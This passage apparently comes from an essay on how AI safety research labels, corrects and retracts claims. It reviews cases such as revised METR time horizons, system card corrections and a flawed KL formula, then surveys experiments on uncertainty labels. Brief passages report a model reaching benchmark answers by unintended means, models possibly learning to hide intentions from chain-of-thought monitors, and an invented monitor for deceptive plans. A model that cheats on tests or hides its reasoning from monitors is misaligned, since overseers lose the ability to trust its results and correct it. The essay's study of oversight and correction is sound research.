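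OpenAI was more careful when it announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved an Erdős conjecture. It published supporting remarks from several mathematicians, including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Outside checking before an announcement takes a lot of work and is hard to do for hundreds of results at once. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in October 2026, including the three that it withdrew a day later.

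### First Proof

First Proof tested whether AI could prove ten research-level statements whose solutions the organisers had not yet published. In the organisers' own trials, AI models produced a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct, Scientific American reported.

OpenAI posted ten attempts at the First Proof problems by an internal model on 14 February 2026, the same day the organisers released their solutions. It at first believed the attempt on problem 2 was "likely correct". On 20 February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), it judged that attempt incorrect, citing the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians, but the failed proof stayed public with the others. OpenAI still gave five other attempts a high chance of being correct and said several more were under review.

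The provisional label "likely" worked as it should. It allowed for some failures, and OpenAI could change its verdict on problem 2 without withdrawing the other five proofs. If OpenAI had been about equally confident in all six, and each was 80–85% likely to be correct, it should have expected about one to fail. Six proofs are far too few to establish that OpenAI was well calibrated, and the status of the other five still depended on expert opinion.

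The labels gave less information about how the model had produced the proofs. OpenAI acknowledged that its staff had sometimes suggested strategies for a retry, asked the model to expand arguments after expert feedback, and chosen the best of several attempts. A proof produced with such help can still be correct, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do alone. Google's team claimed "absolutely no human intervention" for its attempts. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the organisers' new requirements for a second round would check such claims. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians graded the answers in that round, and that seven of the ten problems received a passing grade across four AI systems.

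### Corrections in AI safety

Formal retractions of AI safety papers are very hard to find. Corrections are much more common, and some of the clearest are in system cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 first reported a score of 74.72% on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Seventeen days later, Anthropic lowered the score to 74.01% because a better cheating detector had found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. The changelog includes both scores, the reason for the change, and the fact that Anthropic marked the nine answers wrong instead of running the test again.

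Other changes affect the commitments a document describes. The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 described a commitment covering "all future models" more capable than its predecessor, and a revision in the same month changed this to "all future frontier models". Anthropic said the new wording matched its original commitment. If so, the revision corrected a misquotation, but it still left anyone who had relied on the first version with a narrower promise.

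A developer can also narrow a claim by changing the threshold behind it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticises Anthropic for calling a change to one of its danger thresholds a clarification when, in the critic's view, the change raised the threshold. A model below the new threshold might still be above the old one. The simplest remedy would be to report results against both thresholds for at least one release.

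The most instructive correction concerned the "time horizons" published by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes to do it, that the model completes half the time. People use these figures to judge how soon AI might become dangerous, so overestimates and underestimates can both mislead them.

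METR fits this curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, by fitting a logistic curve that relates the model's probability of success to how long a task takes a person. METR should have chosen the horizon and slope that made the observed results most likely, but its code also subtracted a penalty based on the square of the slope, which made every curve slightly too flat. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

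The slope matters even more at higher reliability. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours therefore has an 80% horizon of 3 hours if β is 1, but only about 1 hour 11 minutes if β is 0.6.

METR had published its estimates with wide error bars. In a January 2026 post, about six weeks before the fix, METR (2026) said the estimates were usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and the post's author had "no idea" whether one Claude model's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. An estimate of 15 hours therefore meant anything from about 7.5 to 30, so the cut to 12 should not have surprised anyone who had read the range, although anyone who had quoted only "15 hours" would have had to correct it.

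However, the corrected figure fell within the error bars partly by luck. METR calculated them by repeatedly resampling its tasks and results, which shows how much the answer depends on the choice of tasks but can't reveal a mistake in the formula, because every resample uses the same formula. Had METR tested thousands of tasks, the error bars would have been narrow and the corrected figure could have fallen well outside them.

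The correction also prompted METR to look for other problems. In one check, it counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. This raised the model's success rate but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper once it no longer had to account for a few careless failures. Leaving out publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. The alternative estimates were mostly within the published error bars, and METR kept its main method.

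METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated log that lists a fix 11 days after the entry that added Claude Opus 4.6. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The warning is effectively a status label for part of the scale, which is probably more useful than one label for the whole measure.

Some estimates are revised because the method was updated, rather than to correct an error. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reissued the estimates in January with more tasks and new testing software. According to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizon rose by only 11%, but the shorter doubling time raises the implied growth from about 4.6 times a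 year to 6.9, which matters much more for forecasts based on the trend.

**A formula that stayed in use.** *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, a 2020 paper from OpenAI, helped establish the method of training language models on human judgements. It included a formula for how far a model's output shifts when the model writes n answers and keeps the one with the best score:

Shift = log n − (n − 1)/n

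The paper presented this as the exact KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, but in general it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, choosing the best of four changes nothing, so the true KL divergence is zero, but the formula gives about 0.64.

Other researchers pointed out the mistake about four years later. By then several alignment studies had used the formula, including work on how models exploit flaws in the scores they are trained to maximise. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Position* that they knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct values would change those results, though any change may well be small.

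Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to hide bad intentions, which would make its reasoning weaker evidence of what it intends. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to its training signal in around 8% of episodes. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, adds that two other Claude models had the same problem. OpenAI found similar accidents in its own training after building a tool to search for them.

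OpenAI's accidents do not require anyone to retract a specific finding. OpenAI argued that they had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood reviewed the evidence for that. Still, people who trusted the models' reasoning because they thought it had not been used in training now have less reason to trust it. None of the four labels covers this situation. A programme would have to keep the claim active with a note, or return it to "conjecture" until someone had tested monitoring again.

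A 2026 LessWrong post tried to map the open problems of AI alignment and express parts of them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One part covered debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue about a claim and a judge decides who won. The post suggested that a single error by the judge leads to a false claim being certified. A commenter read the code and found that the proof covered only one chosen example.

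The Lean code proved that a mistaken judge certifies a false claim in at least one case. This refutes "debate always finds the truth", but it doesn't show that every judging error has this effect, since some errors concern points that never decide the debate. The author agreed that the result should not have appeared as a general theorem and that another theorem had a misleading name.

The post had opened with an epistemic status, which included an admission that it attempted too much in too little time and a request for feedback on specific gaps. This label probably made the concession easier, but it didn't mark any particular theorem as doubtful. The commenter found the problem by reading the code.

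### Did honest labels make correction easier?

| Case | Status at publication | Who found the fault | Time to public correction | What stayed visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT preprint | Plain findings | An outside computer scientist | 131 days after his email | The abstract, with no notice in one index |
| Erdős post | Plain fact | The maintainer of the list | Days | Quotations and screenshots |
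| First Proof, problem 2 | "Likely correct" | Organisers and other mathematicians | 6 days | All ten attempts |
| METR's horizons | Estimates with wide error bars | Finder not named | 11 days for Claude Opus 4.6, longer for older models | A dated log entry and an explanation |
| Sonnet 4.6 score | A precise score | Anthropic | 17 days | Old and new scores |
| OpenAI's 2020 formula | An exact equation | Other researchers | About 4 years | The original equation |
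| Debate theorem | A general result in a tentative post | A commenter | During the discussion | The concession |

Labels don't seem to explain how quickly people corrected these claims. Weil's post carried no hedge and lasted only days, because the person best able to check it read it. The First Proof organisers published solutions on the day OpenAI posted its attempts. In the MIT case, the company was anonymous and the data were private, so outsiders could only argue that the story was implausible. Being easy to check isn't enough by itself. Anyone who knew the right mathematics could have tested the 2020 formula, but apparently nobody did for years.

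Honest labels may have made correction easier. OpenAI changed its verdict on problem 2 in a couple of sentences, whereas Weil deleted his entire post after it drew public ridicule. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the cases are hand-picked and people who label their work carefully may also be more willing to admit mistakes.

How much a label helps depends on the kind of fault. It can warn readers about uncertainty the author knows about, as with an unreviewed proof. It can help a little with unnoticed mistakes by reminding readers that mistakes are possible. It is nearly useless against false data, and may do harm if readers take the label "active" to mean that someone independent has seen the data.

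### What a low count of retractions can mean

AI safety has few formal retractions, and it is tempting to read this as a sign of sound work. The expected number depends on three other things as well:

Retractions = papers × share with a serious fault × chance that someone finds it × chance that the finding leads to a retraction

Two fields can have the same number of retractions even if one has ten times as many faulty papers. Suppose each field publishes 1,000 papers. In the first, 2% have a serious fault, reviewers find half of those, and half of the findings lead to a retraction, which makes five retractions. In the second, 20% have a serious fault, reviewers find a tenth of those, and a quarter of the findings lead to a retraction, which also makes five.

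AI safety looks more like the second field in how rarely outsiders check results, since none of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot cited independent verification. Its papers also often appear in venues with weak means of correcting them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can remove a clearly flawed paper, no way to attach a correction, and no power to make authors withdraw. Authors seldom withdraw papers voluntarily. In one of their examples, a researcher found that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned competing method. He expected no credit for publishing this and never documented it outside Twitter.

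One proposal is for conferences to add a peer-reviewed track for refutations and critiques. This seems worth trying, although a critique in a separate paper still leaves the original unmarked. One critique mentioned in the proposal has 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Conferences also disagree about when a fault is serious enough to require retraction. An analysis found invented references in at least 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. *Machine learning research is not serious research* describes a debate over whether to retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

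Trends in retraction are as hard to interpret as totals. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) examined journal articles from 1980 to 2014 and found that the retraction rate had risen almost twentyfold in 25 years. The rise could reflect worse research or better checking. The median delay between publication and retraction was two years, far longer than in most of the AI cases above, and it had shortened in recent years. If the study grouped delays by year of publication, some of that shortening may be an illusion, because an article from 2013 could not have a five-year delay in data that end in 2014.

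A programme can make its retraction count easier to interpret by also publishing how many claims it rechecked. Five retractions would be alarming if it had rechecked ten claims but reassuring if it had rechecked 500, provided that it chose the claims at random and its checks could find faults.

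## Do readers believe a claim less when it is labelled uncertain?

Researchers have tested several kinds of uncertainty label on readers, but they haven't all measured the same thing. Their experiments bear on four outcomes:

- *Perceived uncertainty*: how uncertain readers think the claim is.
- *Belief in the claim*: how reliable or credible they judge it to be.
- *Trust in the source*: how honest or competent they think the people behind it are.
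- *Discernment*: how much more they believe well-supported claims than poorly supported ones.

A good label on a doubtful claim would make readers see it as more uncertain and believe it less, without making them distrust authors who admit doubt. Few experimenters have measured discernment, the ability to tell good claims from bad ones, because that requires testing both kinds. None of these experiments used the labels "active", "scaffold", "conjecture" and "retracted", and none recruited readers of AI safety research.

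### Ranges and vague warnings

The best evidence on trust comes from *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), which reports five British experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, global warming or tigers in India. One version gave a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second added a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000". A third replaced the range with a statement that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

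On a seven-point scale, readers' trust in the number averaged 4.52 with the single figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. The drop from the single figure to the range was small enough to be due to chance. Trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55, 4.58 and 4.19, in the same order.

To compare studies with different scales, researchers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary:

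d = (average with label − average without label) / standard deviation

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar test on 10,519 people in 12 countries in spring 2020. Participants read that about 17% of people aged 70–80 who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Some also saw a range of 10% to 34%, and others a vague sentence like the British one. The effects below are in standard deviations, and the British figures pool the first four experiments.

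| Outcome | Range, van der Bles and colleagues | Range, Kerr and colleagues | Vague sentence, van der Bles and colleagues | Vague sentence, Kerr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty | +0.43 | +0.13 | +0.88 | +0.28 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.55 | −0.19 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

An effect of −0.55 means that a randomly chosen reader of the vague sentence would trust the number less than a randomly chosen reader of the plain figure about 65% of the time. No effect would give 50%. An effect of −0.15 gives about 54%, so a range reduces trust in the number only slightly, and its effect on trust in the source was not distinguishable from zero in either set of experiments. A vague sentence reduces trust more, probably because readers have to guess how wrong the number might be.

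Ranges may reduce trust so little because many readers take little from them. In their second experiment, with 877 people, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat higher or lower" to "slightly" or "a lot". Neither change made a clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed. People trusted the number a little more with the smallest uncertainty than with the middle one, but trust with the largest didn't differ clearly from either.

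Kerr and colleagues got a similar result in a follow-up with 2,309 people in the UK. One group read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day and rated its uncertainty at 3.99 out of seven. Another group read the same forecast with a range of 371 to 1,081 and rated it no more uncertain, at 3.94, even though the top of the range was almost double the forecast. The vague sentence, which contained less information than the range, raised the rating to 4.44.

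Small details of format also matter. In the third British experiment, with 1,200 people, writing "an estimated 116,000" instead of "116,000" had no detectable effect on perceived uncertainty. A range printed after the figure hardly lowered trust, but a range without the figure, or the figure followed by "±99,000", lowered it by about half a point. In the fourth experiment, which used migration statistics and a sample representative of the UK, the ± format did not clearly lower trust, so the earlier result for that format may not be stable. The vague sentence lowered trust again, from 3.90 to 3.28.

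The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". The range raised perceived uncertainty from 3.31 to 3.56. Neither addition detectably changed trust in the number or in the statisticians. These readers had volunteered for a survey and already trusted the statisticians, so a more suspicious audience might react differently. But writing "approximately" or "an estimated" before a result in a safety paper probably doesn't alert readers that the result is uncertain.

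All of these experiments concern what Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the number itself. A status label mostly expresses indirect uncertainty, which is about the quality of the evidence behind the number. In the invented example of the monitor, the interval around the detection rate was correct for the plans tested, and readers would probably have trusted the number because of it, but it did not show that all the test plans came from one template.

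So a programme can't replace status labels with ranges, and the finding that ranges do little harm to trust doesn't show that the same is true of status labels. One earlier experiment that Kerr and colleagues cite comes closer to testing such labels. It added a caveat to an estimate of Britain's GDP, warning that the figure would probably be revised as new information arrived. The caveat had no effect on trust in the source, which is mildly encouraging for a label like "scaffold".

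### What readers make of "preprint"

"Preprint" is much more like a status label, because it tells readers which checks a paper has not yet passed. In *Caution, Preprint!*, Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle (2022) asked people to rate the credibility of five findings about human behaviour, for example that poverty drains people's attention. They told some people that the findings came from preprints and others that the findings came from peer-reviewed articles. All five had appeared in *Nature* or *Science*.

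| Readers | What they learned about preprints | Rating as preprint | Rating as reviewed article | Difference (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 204 Germans | Only the word | 4.09 | 4.24 | 0.18 |
| 466 Americans | Only the word | 4.58 | 4.73 | 0.14 |
| 113 German students | A long explanation of peer review | 3.67 | 4.15 | 0.70 |
| Americans in a four-way test of 727 | That preprints are not peer reviewed | 4.42 | 4.65 | 0.21 |
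| Same test | A short explanation, supposedly by the authors | 4.39 | 4.65 | 0.25 |
| Same test | The same explanation with no named source | 4.31 | 4.65 | 0.33 |

The word alone had little effect, if any. Both of the first two differences were 0.15 points in the expected direction, but neither is distinguishable from zero. Combining them, with more weight on the larger study, gives an effect of about 0.15, with a 95% interval from roughly 0 to 0.3.

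Wingen and colleagues conclude that a brief explanation solves the problem, and they recommend adding one to every preprint. Their short version explains in three sentences that independent researchers usually evaluate a paper before publication and that nobody has yet done so for this one. The advice seems sound, but the ratings in the last three rows of the table didn't differ significantly from one another, which suggests that most of the benefit may come from plainly stating that the work is not peer reviewed. For a research programme, "conjecture: nobody has tested this" would probably work better than "conjecture" alone and nearly as well as a paragraph on what conjectures are.

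Another study found a much larger gap: after reading the long explanation, 52 people rated preprints in general at 4.00 and reviewed articles at 5.63. They had just read that peer review was the gold standard, and they rated the two side by side, so they could easily tell which answer the researchers expected. But a claim ledger also shows differently labelled claims side by side, so it may have some of the same effect.

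Many participants in these experiments missed the label. Of the 753 Americans recruited for the second study, only 476 (63%) could identify how the findings had been published, even with a second chance after rereading. In the four-way test, 739 of 1,051 (70%) passed a similar check. Wingen and colleagues excluded everyone who failed, so the effects in the table for these studies apply only to readers who had taken in the label. If the unsourced explanation had no effect on the excluded 30%, its average effect across all participants would be about 0.23 instead of 0.33. Wingen and colleagues also set aside another study, which found no effect, because many respondents seemed inattentive. Some of the inattentive participants were probably rushing to get paid, but some people who read real papers are in a hurry too.

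Readers can notice a label without changing what they think. Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, showed 431 American adults and 837 students a news article about mixing brands of vaccine booster. Some versions called the research a preprint "not yet evaluated by outside experts or published in a scientific journal". Separately, some versions hedged the findings with words like "may" and "could".

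Both groups noticed the preprint notice, though the students noticed it much more clearly. It raised the students' rating of the science's uncertainty from 3.67 to 4.06 out of seven, but the adults' rating hardly changed (3.59 without the notice and 3.51 with it). The notice had no detectable direct effect on either group's trust in the scientists or the article, or on their attitude to boosters.

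The more the adults noticed the preprint label, the less uncertain they tended to consider the science (a correlation of −0.20), while students who noticed it more tended to consider the science more uncertain (+0.19). These are only correlations, but misunderstanding of the word "preprint" could plausibly explain the adults' result. In *Public understanding of preprints*, some people asked to define the term thought it meant information that had already passed review, or simply "actual fact". In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, 75% of participants gave a definition that showed they didn't understand the term, according to Lab Manager's *People Don’t Know What a Preprint Is. Here’s Why That Matters*. Alice Fleerackers, who worked on both experiments, concluded in a University of Georgia news release that the label, even with a brief definition, "doesn't seem to move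 the needle".

That is more pessimistic than Wingen and colleagues' conclusion, and the difference may come from how much participants read besides the label. Wingen's participants rated one-line findings, so they had little else to judge by. Wicke's participants read a whole news article, in which the preprint notice was one detail among many. A claim in a ledger is more like the one-line finding, while one in the middle of a paper is more like the article.

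"Active" and "scaffold" seem at least as easy to misread as "preprint".

### Words for probabilities

Publishing definitions helps only a little. The climate panel attaches a numerical range to each of its probability words, and David Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret them. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people's own numbers matched the panel's ranges poorly, and giving them the table of ranges improved the match only slightly. Some interpretations even reversed the order of the terms. People's estimates also tended towards the middle, too low for words meaning high probabilities and too high for words meaning low ones.

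Reading probability words as closer to 50% than they should be directly reduces discernment. Suppose that claims labelled "very likely" turn out true 90% of the time and claims labelled "very unlikely" 10% of the time. A reader who takes the labels to mean 70% and 30% sees a gap of 40 points instead of 80. If there are equally many claims of each kind, this reader's average belief is still correct, at 50%, so an experiment that measured only average belief would miss the error.

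The official tables also define the same word differently. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares three of them. "Likely" means 66–100% for the climate panel, 66–90% for EFSA and 60–90% for NATO, so a 62% chance is "likely" only in NATO's table. *Verbal probabilities* adds that people interpret such words differently depending on how severe the outcome is. This could matter a lot in AI safety, where "unlikely" may describe either a formatting error or a catastrophe.

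The four status labels have no numbers attached. A mathematician may read "conjecture" as something experts expect to be true, while a policy adviser may read it as a guess. Printing a number where one exists could fix this. For example, a programme that had kept records could write "conjecture (about 30% of our past conjectures held up)".

### When the sentence and the label disagree

A label usually accompanies a sentence stating the claim, and the wording of that sentence also affects readers. In medicine, "spin" is wording that makes a trial's result look better than it was. The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* describes an experiment called SPIIN, in which 300 clinicians with experience writing up, running or reviewing trials read abstracts of cancer trials that had found no significant effect on their main outcome. Half of the clinicians read versions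 with spin, and the rest read versions without it.

*‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that people who read spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% interval 0.07 to 1.35), even though they rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous.

A label like "conjecture" is supposed to lower readers' opinion of the evidence and, through that, their belief in the claim, but the clinicians' answers suggest that one can fall while the other rises. If an author writes "our monitor stops deception" and labels it "conjecture", readers may agree that the evidence is weak and still believe that the monitor works.

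The evidence for this is modest. The interval for benefit nearly reaches zero, and only two of the 35 reports in the review looked at how spin affects readers. But one of Wicke and colleagues' results also supports it. The hedges "may" and "could" raised the adults' rating of uncertainty from 3.39 to 3.70, while the preprint notice had no effect. Hedging didn't clearly affect the students, and "estimated" had no effect in the British experiments, so one cautious word won't have much effect by itself. A programme should probably both label the claim and write the sentence so that it would still be accurate without the label.

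### Claims with no label

Labels can also change what people believe about the claims that don't have one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 5,271 Americans 12 true and 12 false news headlines. For some people, six of the false headlines had the warning "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The average accuracy ratings, put on a scale from 0 to 100, were:

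| Headlines | Nobody warned | Some headlines warned |
|---|---|---|
| False, with a warning | – | 18.7 |
| False, without a warning | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| True, without a warning | 53.0 | 54.2 |

The warnings lowered belief in the headlines that had them and slightly raised belief in the others. Pennycook and colleagues call this rise the implied truth effect, because readers can take a missing warning to mean that somebody checked the headline and found it true. Of the participants they asked, 21.5% interpreted it this way.

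Subtracting the ratings of false headlines from those of true ones gives a measure of discernment. This gap was 31.0 points without warnings and 33.4 points with them, counting all the false headlines, so the scheme helped overall. But when some headlines carried warnings, the gap among the unmarked ones was 31.3 points, almost the same as without warnings. People trusted unmarked headlines more, but they weren't noticeably better at telling which of them were true.

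The effect doesn't require anyone to be irrational. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, Bayes' rule gives

P(true | no warning) = p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

where p is the probability the reader gave the headline beforehand and c is the chance that a false headline would have received a warning. Whenever c is above zero, a missing warning should raise belief. (Pennycook and colleagues' full model also allows for mistakes by the fact-checkers and reaches the same conclusion.)

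The same formula applies to a research programme that labels only its conjectures. Suppose it publishes 100 claims, of which 60 are well supported and 40 are conjectures, and it labels 20 of the conjectures but misses the other 20. Of the 80 unmarked claims, 75% are well supported. A reader who knows that the programme labels half of its conjectures should therefore raise their confidence in an unmarked claim from 60% to 75%. The harm comes from overestimating the share that it labels. A reader who thinks it labels 90% of its conjectures will be about 94% confident, which is 19 points too high.

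Labelling is most likely to help claims whose writers haven't noticed the problem. The claim about the monitor was one of these until somebody spotted the template.

In their second study, Pennycook and colleagues asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. They stamped "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines and told people how the checking worked. Willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to 16.1% when the headlines were stamped, but rose to 36.2% when they were not. The rise disappeared when the researchers also stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines. People were then slightly less willing to share unmarked headlines than with no stamps, with the odds about 20% lower.

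This suggests that a programme should label its active claims too, so that a missing label means nobody has assessed the claim. An explicit label such as "not yet assessed" would be clearer still, but the four labels don't include one. With that label, readers would also believe a well-founded new warning about a dangerous model somewhat less until someone assessed it.

The prediction may not fully apply to a programme that labels its own work, because outside fact-checkers applied these warnings, mostly to political headlines. Readers already take an unmarked sentence in a paper as an assertion, so a missing label may raise their belief in it less.

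Competition between programmes may be a bigger problem. Suppose one programme says vaguely that a figure is uncertain, and a rival publishes an equally uncertain figure without comment. Going by the results of the first British experiment, readers would trust the rival's figure about a point more on the seven-point scale. Most of that gap disappears if the first programme gives a range, but a programme often can't express the quality of its evidence as a range.

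### Can a stated probability make a weak claim more convincing?

A common worry about epistemic status notes is that they may make readers believe an essay more instead of less, because opening with "confidence: 70%" makes the author look careful. *Verbal probabilities* reports that some organisations avoid numbers for fear of creating an "illusion of rigor".

The experiments on public statistics count against a strong version of this worry. Neither van der Bles and colleagues nor Kerr and colleagues found that admitting uncertainty significantly raised trust in a number or its source. However, an average can hide opposite reactions. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes older studies of how people react when officials give a range for an environmental health risk. In those studies, 25% to 49% of people took the range as a sign of honesty and competence, and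 8% to 20% took it as the reverse. Kerr and colleagues cite work on earthquake and climate projections in which communicating some kinds of uncertainty did raise trust.

More importantly, the British experiments never showed anyone a probability attached to a belief, as noted in *Paper Summary*, a review of them by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Readers can look up the method behind a statistical agency's range, but an essayist's 70% may be little more than a feeling. The summary still concludes that people given numerical uncertainty "respond the way they should". That seems too generous, because doubling the width of a range made no clear difference to how uncertain the number seemed.

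So the worry remains unresolved for the kind of note that AI safety writers use. A simple precaution is to state where the number comes from. Readers have fairly good reason to be impressed by "70%, because 14 of our last 20 predictions like this came true", but little reason to be impressed by "70%, one author's guess before any testing".

### Would experts respond in the same way?

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public reading about unemployment, disease or politics. Technical readers may respond more strongly to a status label. In Wingen and colleagues' four-way test, the explanation lowered credibility by 0.22 points for a reader with average familiarity with scientific publishing, and by a further 0.12 for each extra point of familiarity on a seven-point scale. The predicted drop is therefore about 0.46 points for a reader two points above average and close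 to zero for a reader two points below. Wicke's students, who probably knew more about science than the general public, also responded more to the preprint notice.

Specialists, however, can often judge the evidence for themselves. Someone who builds monitors would look at how the outside team produced its 200 deceptive plans, and might not care how the claim was labelled. Labels probably matter most to readers who understand the terms but can't easily check the work, such as a researcher from a neighbouring field or a technically trained government adviser. Wording can still sway experts, as it did the clinicians in SPIIN.

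The effect of an uncertainty label may also depend on the subject. Van der Bles and colleagues didn't test emotionally charged topics such as a reader's own health, and the risk of an AI catastrophe is certainly one. They did find that people with positive and negative views of immigration reacted the same way to uncertainty about migration figures. This is some reason to hope that people who fear AI and people who dismiss the danger would also react alike to a label, though human extinction is a very different subject from migration statistics.

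The experiments also measured ratings and intentions shortly after a single reading, and did not require participants to act on a claim. A programme's decisions don't have to depend on what readers believe, because a rule against justifying releases with conjectures can work even if the label changes nobody's mind.

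## Does a label keep working after the first reading?

Many people who use a safety result read the paper months ago, or know the claim only from someone else's summary. They may have forgotten the label, or never seen it because the summary didn't include it.

### Memory

Psychologists have mostly studied claims that people first accept and later learn are wrong. Such claims tend to keep shaping people's reasoning after they are withdrawn, an effect called continued influence. Of the four labels, this research bears most directly on "retracted".

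The standard experiment uses an invented news story. In the version that *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes, people read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire. Some of them later read that the liquids did not cause it, and the rest get no correction. A comparison group never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions. A correction usually makes people rely less on the liquids in their answers, but often still more than the comparison group does. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*, note that this happens even when people can recall the correction.

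A false claim's remaining influence after a correction is small on average. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. About 53% of the time, someone who had read a false claim and its correction would be more influenced by the claim than someone who had never seen it, compared with 50% by chance. The result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

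In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025) report that correcting false claims about science has an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.50) when corrected readers are compared with uncorrected ones. They also found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which a correction failed, so the true effect may be smaller.

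Continued influence has two main explanations. One is that people build a mental picture of an event as they read, and a bare retraction leaves a gap in it. Something must have caused the fire, and a wrong cause can feel better than none. The other is that the claim and its correction both stay in memory, but people sometimes recall only the claim. In one version, the mind attaches a "false" tag to the withdrawn claim, and people can recall the claim on its own but recall the tag only together with the claim. A status label in a ledger has a similar weakness, since anyone can copy the claim without the label.

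A recent experiment favours the mental-picture explanation. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, gave 435 people a story about a waterworks that shut down after fish died. One source accused a company of dumping chemicals, and another withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a journalist or a blogger. Participants who learned which it was before reading the source's statement relied on the accusation more if a journalist had made it and less if a journalist had withdrawn it. The source's occupation made no difference to participants who learned it only after reading the statement, although they knew it before they gave their judgements.

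If status labels work in the same way, a programme should print "Conjecture:" before a claim rather than in brackets after it. Hey and colleagues varied the credibility of the sources and not the status of the claim, so this is an extrapolation, but moving the label takes no extra work.

An advance warning by itself only partly solves the problem. A forum post, *Potential downsides of EA's epistemic norms (which overall seem great to me)*, applies this research to epistemic status notes and quotes an experiment in which people were warned before reading. A detailed warning that withdrawn information can continue to influence people made them rely on it less. A general reminder that facts aren't always checked before publication had a smaller effect. Adding an alternative explanation of the event to the detailed warning reduced people's reliance further but didn't eliminate it. The post concludes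 that a note at the top of an essay is worthwhile but doesn't make it safe to publish claims without checking them.

A vague note such as "epistemic status: speculative" seems closer to the general reminder, which was the weaker of the two. A label that states what nobody has tested about a specific claim is closer to the detailed warning.

### Writing a retraction that people remember

A replacement explanation is the most useful thing a correction can include. Ecker and colleagues recommend telling readers what actually happened, because this fills the gap a plain denial leaves. They also suggest stating the false claim only once, with a warning just before it, and ending with the accurate information.

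In the invented example of the monitor for deceptive AI plans, a plain denial would be "We retract our claim that the monitor flags 88% of deceptive plans." Readers would still wonder how a careful outside team got 88%, and some would probably go on thinking that the monitor was fairly good. A better notice would be:

"All the deceptive plans in our test came from one template, and the monitor was reacting to the template's stock phrases. When we rewrote the plans, it flagged 31% of them. We therefore retract our claim that it flags 88% of deceptive plans."

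Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, which is encouraging for programmes that retract their own work. But corrections work less well when the source was credible, people had heard the claim several times, or the correction came late. All three conditions apply when a respected programme retracts a well-known result two years after publication.

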